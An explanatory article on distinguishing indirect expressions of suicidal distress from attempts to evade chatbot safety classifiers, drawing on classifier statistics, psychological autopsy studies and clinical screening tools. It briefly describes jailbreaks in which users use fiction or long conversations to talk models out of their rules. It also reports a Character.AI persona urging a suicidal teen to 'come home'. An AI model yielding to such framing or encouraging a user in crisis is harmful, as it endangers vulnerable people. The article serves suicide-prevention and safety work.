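# Telling indirect expressions of distress apart from attempts to evade AI safety classifiers

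## What are indirect distress and filter evasion, and why are they confused?

People tell chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude about suicidal thoughts, and the companies use automated filters to find these messages. Many people in a suicidal crisis never state it outright, but convey their thoughts or intent through a metaphor, a joke, a fictional character or an unnamed friend. This is called indirect disclosure. Other users choose a wording or framing to obtain something that a safety system would otherwise withhold. This is called filter evasion, and a successful case is a jailbreak. The two kinds of message often look alike, so a filter that works from the text alone can misclassify one as the other.

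A user might open a conversation by asking a chatbot for a short story in which a character says goodbye to everyone. The same words could come from a novelist finishing a last chapter, or from someone who is thinking of suicide and finds it easier to give the goodbye to a character than to say it themselves. They could also come from someone using the story to get material that the chatbot would refuse to give in a plain answer.

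Earlier messages sometimes help to tell distress from evasion. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the general point that a request which looks ordinary or ambiguous alone can mean something else after signs of distress or harmful intent. The story looks like a disclosure if the same user wrote an hour ago that nobody would miss them, and like evasion if they spent that hour rephrasing one refused question. But both kinds of user may approach the subject slowly, which makes history a weaker guide. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, note that people may disclose suicidal thoughts only in passing or indirectly, after many turns. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describe jailbreaks in which a user gradually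 talks a model out of its rules over a long conversation.

The problem persists in newer models. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with creative writing and roleplay about suicide, a category that includes the farewell story.

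### Two questions under one label

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels a user's message or an AI's reply safe or unsafe, so that the system can act on the label. Some classifiers also assign a category. Llama Guard, which Meta offers to developers, has one called "Suicide & Self-Harm", and Saltz and Leibowicz list it among the safeguards that AI companies had in place in early 2026. Even with a category, the label "unsafe" combines two questions that have separate answers: whether the person is at risk, and whether they chose their wording to get past a filter.

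The farewell story can fall into any of four combinations:

| | Wording not chosen to get past a filter | Wording chosen to get past a filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Person at risk** | Someone in crisis puts their own goodbye in a character's mouth | Someone in crisis uses the story to obtain material that the chatbot withholds |
| **Person not at risk** | A novelist writes a farewell scene | Someone curious, hostile or testing the system uses the story to obtain withheld material |

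The top right cell does occur, so a system can't treat evidence of evasion as evidence that the person is fine.

The right response depends on which case the system is facing. In its statement on community safety, OpenAI promises users in distress de-escalation and a route to crisis services, while people it detects trying to plan violence can lose access to its products. A person in crisis who gets a response designed for misuse may get a bare refusal or have the conversation ended, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off then may itself be a harm. A novelist who gets the same response experiences over-refusal, where the system declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The opposite mistake is to treat evasion as ordinary fiction and write what the system should have withheld, which is most dangerous when the person asking is also at risk.

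In its December 2025 account of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic acknowledges that intentions in these conversations are often "genuinely ambiguous". Its tests of single messages put fiction, research questions and indirect expressions of distress together in a separate group for unclear cases.

### Ideation, intent, plan and self-injury

"At risk" covers several states. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead or not to wake up, and active when they think of killing themselves, with or without a plan. A plan is some worked-out idea of how or when, and intent is the resolve to act. A person may think about a plan for years with no intent to carry it out, or may form the intent with hardly any plan.

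Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. Saltz and Leibowicz place it at one end of a spectrum that continues through passive ideation, active ideation, planning and intent to preparation and attempt, and they say people move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. The placement is a little awkward, since NSSI by definition excludes the wish to die and the same primer calls it a distinct phenomenon. It is practical to handle NSSI and suicidal thoughts together because they often occur in the same people and their signs overlap, but they call for different help. Dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for both, teaches people who self-injure other ways of coping, whereas suicidal thoughts may need more intensive safety planning (a written agreement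 on warning signs, supports and contacts). If a classifier has one category for everything, the chatbot can't use its output to choose which kind of help to offer.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) gives a sense of how far the states overlap. It surveyed 202 people, 94.6% of whom had ever received a mental-health diagnosis, so its percentages don't apply to the general public. Over the previous 12 months, 47.5% had wished to be dead, 37.1% had had active suicidal thoughts and 20.8% had injured themselves without suicidal intent. Some form of suicidal ideation was reported by 51.5%. If that figure includes both passive and active ideation, about a third of the sample had both, and about 14% had only the passive kind. Someone in that 14% could truthfully answer "no" if a chatbot asked whether they were thinking of killing themselves, and could still have written the farewell story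 about their own life.

### Where the safety checks sit

A chatbot's safety system has several parts, and "the filter" can mean any of them.

The first is the model's own training. According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language. Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate answers. On its website, it also gives Claude standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. If a user asks for the farewell story, a model with this training might write it, write it and ask how the user is doing, or decline.

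A classifier separate from the model may scan what the user writes. Anthropic runs a small model of this kind on active conversations. Its published protocol for suicide risk covers detection of users who express suicidal thoughts, users who want to help someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A novelist writing about suicide and a person in crisis would therefore probably both trigger the classifier, by design.

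Another classifier may check the reply before the user sees it. OpenAI automatically blocks responses that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training. It has also admitted that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

The system then acts on the label. It can refuse or pass the conversation to a different model; OpenAI re-routes some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. The system can also show a crisis banner with links to helplines, as Claude's website does. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system, not from Claude, and that users can dismiss it for about two hours. Anthropic would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. This is reasonable for a banner, which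 leaves the novelist's story intact, but would be much less so for a refusal or a suspended account.

ChatGPT can also notify someone the user trusts, through an optional feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Adult users choose the contact. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a small trained team reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the conversation.

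One of these parts may catch what another misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot that has a conversational model and an independent safety classifier. A language model screened the transcripts and flagged 800 as possibly involving suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. Ash's classifier had already detected 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 real cases. In 77 of the 80, the conversational model had still given the user crisis resources. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger, and later wrote only in the code. Those later messages did not trigger the classifier because they did not appear to be about suicide.

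### Measuring a classifier

Suppose a classifier screens 100 messages, 10 of which come from people with suicidal thoughts. The base rate, the share of all messages that are real cases, is 10%. The classifier flags 8 of those 10, so its sensitivity (also called recall) is 80%. It also flags 9 of the 90 harmless messages, so its false positive rate is 10% and its specificity is 90%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged messages that are real cases, is 8 out of 17, or 47%.

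Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 1 message in 100 is a real case and the classifier performs as before, it will average 0.8 correct flags and 9.9 wrong ones per 100 messages. Its positive predictive value drops from 47% to about 7.5%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

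What counts as a "real case" also depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. Someone in crisis who writes their goodbye into a story, without thinking about any filter, is a real case for a classifier meant to detect risk, but a false positive if one meant to detect evasion flags them. A single accuracy figure for an "unsafe" label doesn't show whether the classifier is good at detecting risk or evasion.

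In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the screening model's results. The clinicians found 6 real cases, a base rate of 1%. The model had flagged 11 conversations, including all 6, so its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its positive predictive value 54.5%. Because there were only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 54.1% to 100%. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

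### How common these conversations are

The most widely used figures on scale are two estimates for ChatGPT that OpenAI published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. It gave no separate period for the message figure. It described both figures as initial estimates that might change significantly as its methods developed.

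ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. In May 2026, Belli and colleagues still cited that number as the count of people who express suicidal intent or a plan. This slightly overstates what OpenAI measured, which was indicators of potential planning or intent in text, without clinical assessment. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, because the same person may appear in many weeks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that one user may have several matching conversations, and that a conversation lasting more than a week may count more than once, so the number of users isn't the number of conversations.

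The message figure shows how hard the classifier's job is on a general-purpose chatbot. Take the screening model from the Ash audit, with its perfect sensitivity and 99.2% specificity, and apply it to 100,000 messages at OpenAI's rate of 0.05%. It would flag all 50 real cases along with roughly 840 harmless messages, so about one flag in 18 would be correct. (This is only an illustration, since the audit scored whole conversations and OpenAI's rate is for single messages.)

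The message estimate includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts, while the user estimate counts only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The 1.2 million figure therefore leaves out anyone who spoke of suicide that week only through a story, a joke or a code. OpenAI has not published a weekly count of those users.

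## How do people in crisis express suicidal intent indirectly, and why?

The psychiatrist Eli Robins and his colleagues studied 134 consecutive suicides in St. Louis between May 1956 and May 1957, using an interview of a few hundred questions, according to Outlook's *The Question of Suicide*. Soon after each death they interviewed relatives, friends, workmates, doctors and ministers. Their paper, *The Communication of Suicidal Intent* (1959), reports that 69% of the dead had communicated suicidal ideas, usually repeatedly and to many people, but only 41% had specifically said they intended to kill themselves. The other 28% had raised the subject without, as far as anyone remembered, stating an intention. Some of them may still have spoken plainly, for example by saying "I want to die", so not all of the 28% were necessarily hinting. But someone listening only for stated intent would have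 missed about two in five of those who had spoken.

Later estimates are lower. *The communication of suicidal intentions* (Pompili, Belvederi Murri and colleagues, 2016) pooled 36 studies of 14,601 people who had died by suicide and found that 44.5% had communicated their intentions, though rates varied greatly between studies. Rates were lower in studies that counted only spoken statements and higher in better-conducted studies. The researchers think 44.5% is probably an underestimate because of how the studies defined communication.

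Surveys of living people can measure how many have told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, by Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, combined 94 studies with just over a million participants, including some who had died. One of the researchers reported in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone* that fewer than half had told someone, and only about 38% had when the thoughts or behaviour were from the past month.

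Surveys differ widely on how many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody. *Suicidal ideation disclosure* covers 1,616 Australian adults who had thought of suicide in the past year, 39% of whom had told nobody. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* reports that 48% had told nobody, and that people with few social contacts were more likely to stay silent. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,074 Americans who had had suicidal thoughts at any time in their lives, about 24% of whom had never told anyone. Black and Hispanic participants were less likely than white participants to have told someone. The American figure is probably lower partly because people have longer to tell someone over a lifetime than over a year.

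These surveys provide little information about hints. Someone who once told his wife he was tired of everything could answer either yes or no when a researcher asks whether he disclosed suicidal thoughts. Long interviews, most of them with small groups, show more clearly what hints sound like.

### Metaphor, euphemism and talk about other people

For *On the margins of suicide*, Silva, Avanci and Assis (2024) interviewed nine women aged 23 to 25 from poor and violent districts of São Gonçalo, near Rio de Janeiro. A long-running study of local children had recorded a history of suicidal behaviour or self-injury in all nine. Although the interviewers explained the subject beforehand, the women had difficulty speaking in the first person or using words directly related to suicide.

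Some people used metaphors. One woman described her state as lying on a hospital stretcher, able to see the doctor but none of her family, and gradually realising that nobody was coming. A program searching her description for words about death would find none.

Linguists have started to study such language systematically. *Large Language Models in Metaphor Identification*, by Simon, Bajzát and colleagues, describes a tool they are building to find metaphors in posts about suicidal thoughts on a Hungarian support forum. The tool looks up a word's basic meaning in a dictionary, works out its meaning in the post, and uses a language model to check whether the meaning in the post is a figurative extension of the basic one. In a small preliminary test, about 83% of the expressions that GPT-4o labelled as metaphors matched human annotators' judgement, compared with 59% for a weaker model. The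 tool doesn't rate suicide risk. The researchers also want to separate metaphors typical of suicidal thinking from those people use in any crisis, and metaphors such as drowning or hitting a wall could belong to either group.

Literal words about death are also unreliable signs of suicidal intent. In *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack*, Ptaszynski, Zasko-Zielinska and colleagues (2021) analysed Reddit posts that were suicidal or only appeared to be. People on gaming forums, for example, often talk about dying. The researchers found that death-related words indicated a suicidal post only when combined with certain other features, such as first-person pronouns or language about the future.

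Euphemism is closer to plain speech, but it can be hard to tell whether a phrase is a euphemism. Two of the Brazilian women said they had wanted to "disappear". The first was talking about her mother's beatings, and added that she had wanted to "almost die". The second thought she had never wanted to kill herself. She had wanted to crawl into a hole where nobody could see her, and to come back if there was a solution. Silva and colleagues treat both as indirect references to self-harm, but the second woman may have meant "disappear" literally.

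Hofmann and Wagner (2023), in *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, collected similar phrases in Germany. They used a method called psychological autopsy, in which researchers reconstruct a death from relatives' accounts and documents. They interviewed 15 women who had each lost a brother, son, partner or father to suicide three to twelve months earlier. Some of the men had said they couldn't do this anymore, or had asked relatives to "let me go".

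Hofmann and Wagner write in their abstract that men communicated suicidal thoughts "mainly indirectly", but their counts don't support this. Five relatives reported direct statements, three reported indirect ones, and seven said the man had never talked about suicide or death. The mismatch may arise partly because Hofmann and Wagner listed some remarks separately as "signs of suicide", including men's comments that they wouldn't grow old anyway. Counting those as communication would raise the indirect share.

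People also talk about someone else instead of themselves. The Brazilian women constantly brought up other people, known to them or not, to explain why someone might harm themselves. Researchers sometimes encourage this deliberately. For *Talking really does matter* (2022), Hafford-Letchfield, Hanna and colleagues interviewed older people in the UK about suicide, framing questions in the third person so that participants could reveal as much or as little about themselves as they liked. Most described friends and relatives, and only a few spoke of their own suicidal thoughts.

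When people ask for help for a friend, the friend is often real. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) recorded what American teenagers typed on their phones and found that some were asking for help for a friend they were worried about.

### Stories and role-play

In *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims* (2021), Balt, Mérelle and colleagues report a psychological autopsy of 35 people under 20 who died by suicide in the Netherlands in 2017, based on interviews with 54 parents and 19 peers. At least 13 of the 18 girls had expressed suicidal thoughts or intent in diaries, online posts, drawings or fictional stories about dying. They report one combined count for these forms, so we can't tell how many girls used fiction.

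Balt and colleagues classed the stories as explicit communication, which is easy to accept when we know that the writer later killed herself. A teacher who received the same story as homework would have had much less evidence that she was suicidal.

In role-play, a chatbot's character can take a euphemism for suicide literally. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had spent months talking to a Character.AI persona based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the lawsuit his mother, Megan Garcia, filed in October 2024, he promised the character in their last exchange that he would come home to her, and the character asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he came home right away, and the character urged him to do so moments before he died.

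Within the story, "coming home" meant a lover's return, and the persona's reply fits that meaning. But Setzer had earlier told the same character that he thought about killing himself, which suggested that the phrase referred to suicide. In January 2026, Garcia, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms, so no trial decided whether Character.AI was responsible for what its persona wrote.

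### Jokes and offhand remarks

The boys in the Dutch study were much less direct than the girls. Of the 17 boys, 6 had spoken unequivocally about suicidal thoughts or plans in the years before they died, compared with 15 of the 18 girls. More often, the boys asked about death or reincarnation, gave opinions on suicide in general, or joked. When one boy's parents went shopping and asked whether he needed anything, he named an object associated with suicide, and they thought he was joking.

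A joke can also make an explicit statement deniable. One young man in Hofmann and Wagner's study repeatedly said he would kill himself if he had not achieved certain things by age 25. His family had a macabre sense of humour, and he laughed the remark off by asking his mother whether she really believed it, which she did not.

Blaming these parents would be unfair, since most such remarks don't come from someone about to die. *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* covers 1.88 million tweets that contained suicide-related keywords and apparently came from England or its time zone. Its classifier labelled 48% of them as flippant, such as complaints about a television programme, and 5.7% as possible suicidal intent.

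Even among teenagers at high risk, joking is common. In one of the groups Bloom and colleagues studied, staff confirmed 4,399 phone entries as suicide-related. They judged an estimated 20.2% to be jokes or hyperbole, and only 14.5% to be authentic statements of the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. "Authentic" here means the staff didn't think the writer was joking. It isn't a clinical finding, and the Dutch and German parents got the same kind of judgement wrong about children they knew well.

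Offhand remarks are harder still, because they may not mention suicide at all. A Dutch boy said "I am never going to be old anyway", and some of the German men made similar remarks. Hafford-Letchfield and colleagues heard many examples from 15 people aged 70 to 89, whom they had not selected for any experience of suicidal thoughts. Their friends and relatives had said that nobody needed them around anymore, or "my time is up". The participants took such remarks to mean that the person was thinking of suicide.

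An 85-year-old who says "my time is up" may also be speaking calmly about age. One participant thought that some people who say such things really want to go, while others are looking for an opening to talk. Another, who was in her early eighties and had spent decades in an unhappy marriage, said she didn't want to kill herself but sometimes wondered whether going on was worth it, which is close to passive ideation.

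### Farewells and preparations

Some people communicate suicidal intent mainly through their actions. According to relatives, six of the Dutch girls had been saying goodbye without announcing it. They repeatedly told people they loved them, ordered large numbers of gifts, or met friends they had not seen in a long time. One rearranged her bedroom with pictures and objects from her life. A German man said an unusually intense goodbye to his family one evening, "in case one of us doesn't wake up anymore".

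Practical preparations seem a more definite sign of suicidal intent, but families often don't notice them in time. Five of the 15 German men had made arrangements such as passing on passwords, cancelling insurance or transferring money, and their relatives noticed only after the death. One had left exactly enough in his bank account to cover the outstanding bills. Among the Dutch young people, 18 of 35 had made preparations in their last months, and in 8 of those cases the family found out only after the death. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with closing accounts or writing a will could be preparing for suicide, though far more people do so for ordinary reasons.

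A person's mood can improve at the same time. Thirteen of the Dutch young people had seemed happier or more relaxed shortly before they died, some for a day and some for weeks. Some parents thought their child had made a final decision. Balt and colleagues say their study can't explain the change and the wider evidence is inconclusive.

### The problem of hindsight

After a suicide, relatives search the person's last weeks for signs, and they may see meaning in ordinary events that had none. One of the German men cleaned his car and the basement, which he would normally never have done. At the time, his family was pleased and thought he was getting better. Thirteen of the 15 relatives had noticed some change, but only two had felt at the time that it might mean the man was suicidal.

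They may well be right about the car, but neither study had a comparison group, so we can't tell how often men who are not suicidal suddenly clean their cars, or how often teenagers who are not suicidal buy too many presents. To avoid reading too much into such behavior, Balt and colleagues counted implicit communication only in the last months of life, because they assumed that most of the young people were having suicidal thoughts by then.

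Accounts given after a death can also leave out warning signs. The Dutch interviews took place 18 to 30 months after the deaths, long enough for people to forget a remark, and some parents may have found it painful to describe one they had dismissed. The parents also knew little about what their sons had written on gaming chat servers. Hofmann and Wagner reached families sooner but heard from only one relative per man.

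Phone records like those of Bloom and colleagues don't rely on memory, because they capture the words as the person types them, but they don't record what the person meant. The examples in the autopsy studies look much clearer on the page than they would have in a live conversation, when nobody knew the outcome.

### Why people don't say it outright

Shame is the most familiar reason people express suicidal intent indirectly. The older people in the UK study described a generation brought up to keep a stiff upper lip and to see asking for help as weakness. The women in São Gonçalo explained suicide as an illness or a sin, and one said that people who kill themselves will have no salvation. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to avoid talking about suicide in the first person.

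Silva and colleagues doubt that taboo is the whole explanation. Eight of the nine women described symptoms consistent with a mental disorder at some point, but only four had ever received psychotherapy. The researchers think the women had learned to speak of their distress from a distance because other people had never treated it as real.

Listeners avoid the subject too. *Words Left Unspoken*, a paper on relatives of people who had survived a suicide attempt, describes some who never said "suicide" during the interview and paused where the word would have come. One mother said she would "skirt around it" with her child. In the Dutch study, a parent asked questions over WhatsApp that she didn't dare ask face to face. A person who hears everyone around them avoid a word may reasonably conclude that they should avoid it as well.

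Many people are also undecided about suicide, and their words reflect this. Schuler, Baer and colleagues (2022), in *A Psychometric Pilot Study Examining the Functions of Suicidal Communications*, surveyed American online workers who had communicated suicidal thoughts in the past year. They began with 35 possible reasons for doing so and expected these to fall into four groups: seeking help, preparing for death, relieving emotion and resolving ambivalence. Statistical analysis didn't support this grouping, and only four items were kept: a final attempt to get help, a wish to get closer to the listener, the belief that the listener would support the person's decision either way, and a wish to avoid an immediate response or have a way out of the conversation.

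Schuler and colleagues interpret all four as ways of resolving ambivalence. The last item comes close to testing a listener. A joke or a story offers such a way out because the speaker can see how the other person reacts and then take it back. This is suggestive at best, because the survey asked about suicidal communication in general and the researchers discarded more than half of their data for poor quality. They also concede that they may have found a single motive because they wrote too many questions about it.

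Others keep quiet to protect the people around them. Mothers and friends of the Dutch girls described constant guilt and a sense of being a burden. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR (*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026) that many Americans feel they can't turn to each other for this reason. She said a free chatbot that is always available and doesn't judge has an obvious appeal.

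Fear of the consequences can matter more than shame when people hide suicidal thoughts from a therapist. In a 2020 paper, Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber studied 66 therapy clients who had done so. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalised against their will, and some expected this even if they admitted only to mild thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the therapist reduced that threat or was open about how it worked. For these clients, an indirect remark could be a way to discuss the feeling without risking hospitalisation.

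People in therapy sometimes keep suicidal thoughts to themselves for reasons other than fear. *Non-disclosing youth* reports a survey of young people, most of them with a diagnosed mental disorder, in which 191 of 490 (39%) had not told their mental health professional about their suicidal thoughts. Among those who kept silent, 59% had not made the thoughts a priority, compared with 26% of those who had spoken about them. Some of those who kept silent may have used the session for other problems.

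Some people can't put their distress into words. Many of the attempt survivors interviewed for *Factors related to suicide’s unpredictability* had found it hard to identify what they were feeling, so they couldn't describe it to anyone. Some hid their need for support while longing for someone to step in. One Dutch boy kept telling his mother that he was losing his mind. When she asked what that meant, he said nothing, and if she pressed him, he told her to stop.

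### Telling a chatbot and nobody else

How openly someone speaks can depend on who is listening. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American public health analyst, told her parents in 2024 that she was sleeping badly and felt anxious, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". As NPR reports, she did not tell them, her best friend or her therapist that she was suicidal, but she did tell ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist called Harry. She died in February 2025. Months later her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on her laptop.

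Her therapist therefore had less information than the chatbot. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. The family chose not to sue, and Reiley campaigns for industry changes instead.

Reiley may be right, but one case can't show whether a chatbot causes this kind of concealment or gives an outlet to someone who would have told nobody. Research on older kinds of internet use is mixed. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, a survey of mental health patients in the UK, found that those who had gone online for suicide-related purposes were more likely than other patients to have told someone about their thoughts, most often a professional. But people willing to answer such a survey may be unusually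 open. The paper also cites two studies of young people in which those who went online for help were less likely to disclose their difficulties or seek treatment offline.

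## How do clinicians interpret ambiguous statements, and how well do such statements predict suicide?

Clinicians hear the same hints as families, but they have a method for finding out what those hints mean. *Staying safe from suicide*, NHS England's guidance for mental health practitioners, gives "there's not much point any longer" as an example of a remark that practitioners should try to clarify. The patient may have given up on finding a job, lost faith in a treatment or begun to think about suicide, so the practitioner has to ask what they mean.

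### Asking directly

NHS England suggests telling patients that many people have thoughts of ending their lives, then asking whether they have had them too. It warns against asking "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?", since a patient who is ashamed or afraid can just agree. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk* cites earlier research showing that the wording of doctors' questions biases patients' replies. Psychiatrists had asked about suicidal thoughts in only 77 of the 319 visits screened for the study.

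If the patient says yes, the clinician asks what the thoughts are, whether the patient intends to act on them and whether there is a plan. The clinician also asks about past attempts, what has kept the patient safe so far, and whether anything dangerous is within reach, so that someone can help make the patient's surroundings safer. Two patients could open with the same remark and need different help. One may have felt for years that life is pointless but never made a plan, and want to see a daughter graduate. The other may have begun thinking about suicide on Monday and chosen a date.

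Guideline Central's *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* summarises American recommendations, which add psychiatric symptoms, physical illness, social circumstances and recent life events to the list. The guideline grades this recommendation as weak.

NHS England wants practitioner and patient to turn the answers into a shared account of the problem, which it calls a safety formulation. Its example is a man named Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed and hasn't ruled out trying again. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden, and less likely to because of his brother, exercise and his hopes for a new business. A clinician would need most of this information to help him, but could learn none of it from "there's not much point any longer".

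The clinician then has to keep asking, because the answers go out of date. NHS England says suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan or intention to do so even minutes before.

Repeated contact can also reveal contradictions that a single visit would not. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* covers more than 23,000 emergency and inpatient encounters at a children's hospital that screened all its patients for suicide risk. In 74 of them, a patient who had reported a suicide attempt at an earlier visit denied ever having made one. Patients who denied the attempt were also more likely to deny recent suicidal thoughts.

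### Does asking put the idea in someone's head?

Some people avoid asking about suicide because they fear causing harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) notes that clinicians, researchers and ethics committees have all worried that asking could make suicidal thoughts or behaviour more likely. Blades and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis, pooling data from earlier studies that covered 20 samples and 13,192 participants. The National Elf Service's summary gives the conclusion in its title, *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*.

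*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles and also found no significant negative effect of asking about suicide. *What's the harm in asking* pooled eight studies that compared people researchers had asked about suicide or self-harm with people they had not asked. Asking had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, non-suicidal self-injury or psychological distress. The best evidence came from randomised trials, none of which the reviewers rated at high risk of bias.

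"No significant effect" doesn't rule out a small effect in either direction, and the reviews probably share many studies, so they aren't fully independent. But if asking about suicide often made people suicidal, these pooled comparisons should have picked it up. I would be more careful about extending the result to chatbots. The people in Blades and colleagues' review had agreed to take part in research. People who haven't, such as someone a chatbot questions halfway through a farewell story, may react differently.

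### The Columbia scale, step by step

Many clinicians use a fixed set of questions to make sure they leave nothing out. One of the best known is the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Three American universities developed it for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression, according to Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, and people with no mental health training can use it. The short version, set out in Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), has six questions. In paraphrase, they are:

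1. Have you wished you were dead, or that you could fall asleep and not wake up?
2. Have you had thoughts of killing yourself?
3. Have you thought about how you might do it?
4. Have you had some intention of acting on these thoughts?
5. Have you started to work out the details, and did you intend to carry out the plan?
6. Have you ever done, started or prepared to do anything to end your life? If so, was it in the past three months?

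The interviewer always asks questions 1 and 2. If the answer to question 2 is yes, the interviewer asks all the others. If it is no, the interviewer skips to question 6. The form has separate columns for the past month and for the worst point in the person's life.

Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, describe the general guidelines for interpreting the answers. A person whose only yes is to question 1 or 2 is at low risk, a yes to question 3 means moderate risk, and a yes to question 4, 5 or 6 means high risk. Here is how four people who all said "there's not much point any longer" might come out:

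| What the speaker's situation turns out to be | Answers for the past month, and question 6 | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Has stopped applying for jobs | No to 1, 2 and 6 | None |
| Hopes not to wake up, but has no thoughts of suicide | Yes to 1, no to 2 and 6 | Low |
| Thinks about suicide and has considered how, but doesn't intend to act | Yes to 1, 2 and 3, no to the rest | Moderate |
| Has had no such thoughts this month, but made an attempt six weeks ago | No to 1 and 2, yes to 6 | High |

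Question 1 identifies people with only passive thoughts, whom question 2 would miss. The last row shows why the interviewer asks question 6 even after two "no" answers. Question 6 covers only what the person did to end their life, which separates suicidal behaviour from non-suicidal self-injury.

### How well do the answers predict suicide?

The risk levels are the most disputed part of this approach. NHS England tells practitioners to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk, which it calls "unacceptable". It says that of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and clinicians had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. One bereaved parent says their son was rated low risk the day before he died, after an assessment that consisted of "three crude questions from a checklist".

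The four-in-five figure is weaker evidence against the ratings than it seems. If clinicians rate nearly all their patients as low risk, most deaths will come from that group even when the ratings carry some information. To judge the ratings, we also need to know how many people with each rating survived.

Bjureberg and colleagues checked the national death register for 18,684 consecutive patients whom staff at Stockholm's only psychiatric emergency department had assessed with the Columbia screener. Thirteen patients died by suicide within a week and 107 within a year. The best cut-off was a yes to question 3 or higher on the ideation questions. Its sensitivity was 56.5% for suicide within a week and 41.4% for suicide within a year, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the patients who didn't die by suicide. Of the 3,776 patients at or above the cut-off, 7 (about 1 in 540) died by suicide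 within a week and 37 (about 1 in 100) within a year.

The one-week sensitivity is very uncertain because it is based on only 13 deaths. Bjureberg and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 53.7% to 59.2%, which seems much too narrow. A standard calculation for 7 out of 13 gives roughly 25% to 81%. About a fifth of the patients also lacked a complete rating, so the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. These patients were more likely to be men and to have a psychotic or substance use disorder.

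Staff immediately admitted 51% of the patients who scored at or above the cut-off and 28% of those who scored below it, so they clearly didn't rely on the score alone. Admission may have saved some of the high-risk patients, which would have made the screener look less accurate than it was. Some of the low-risk patients were probably admitted for reasons unrelated to suicide.

Evidence from other settings is consistent with this. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered almost 4.7 million people and 5,811 suicides.

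| | All studies | Psychiatric patients | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | 41% | 46% | 22% |
| **Specificity** | 86% | 81% | 96% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 1.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |

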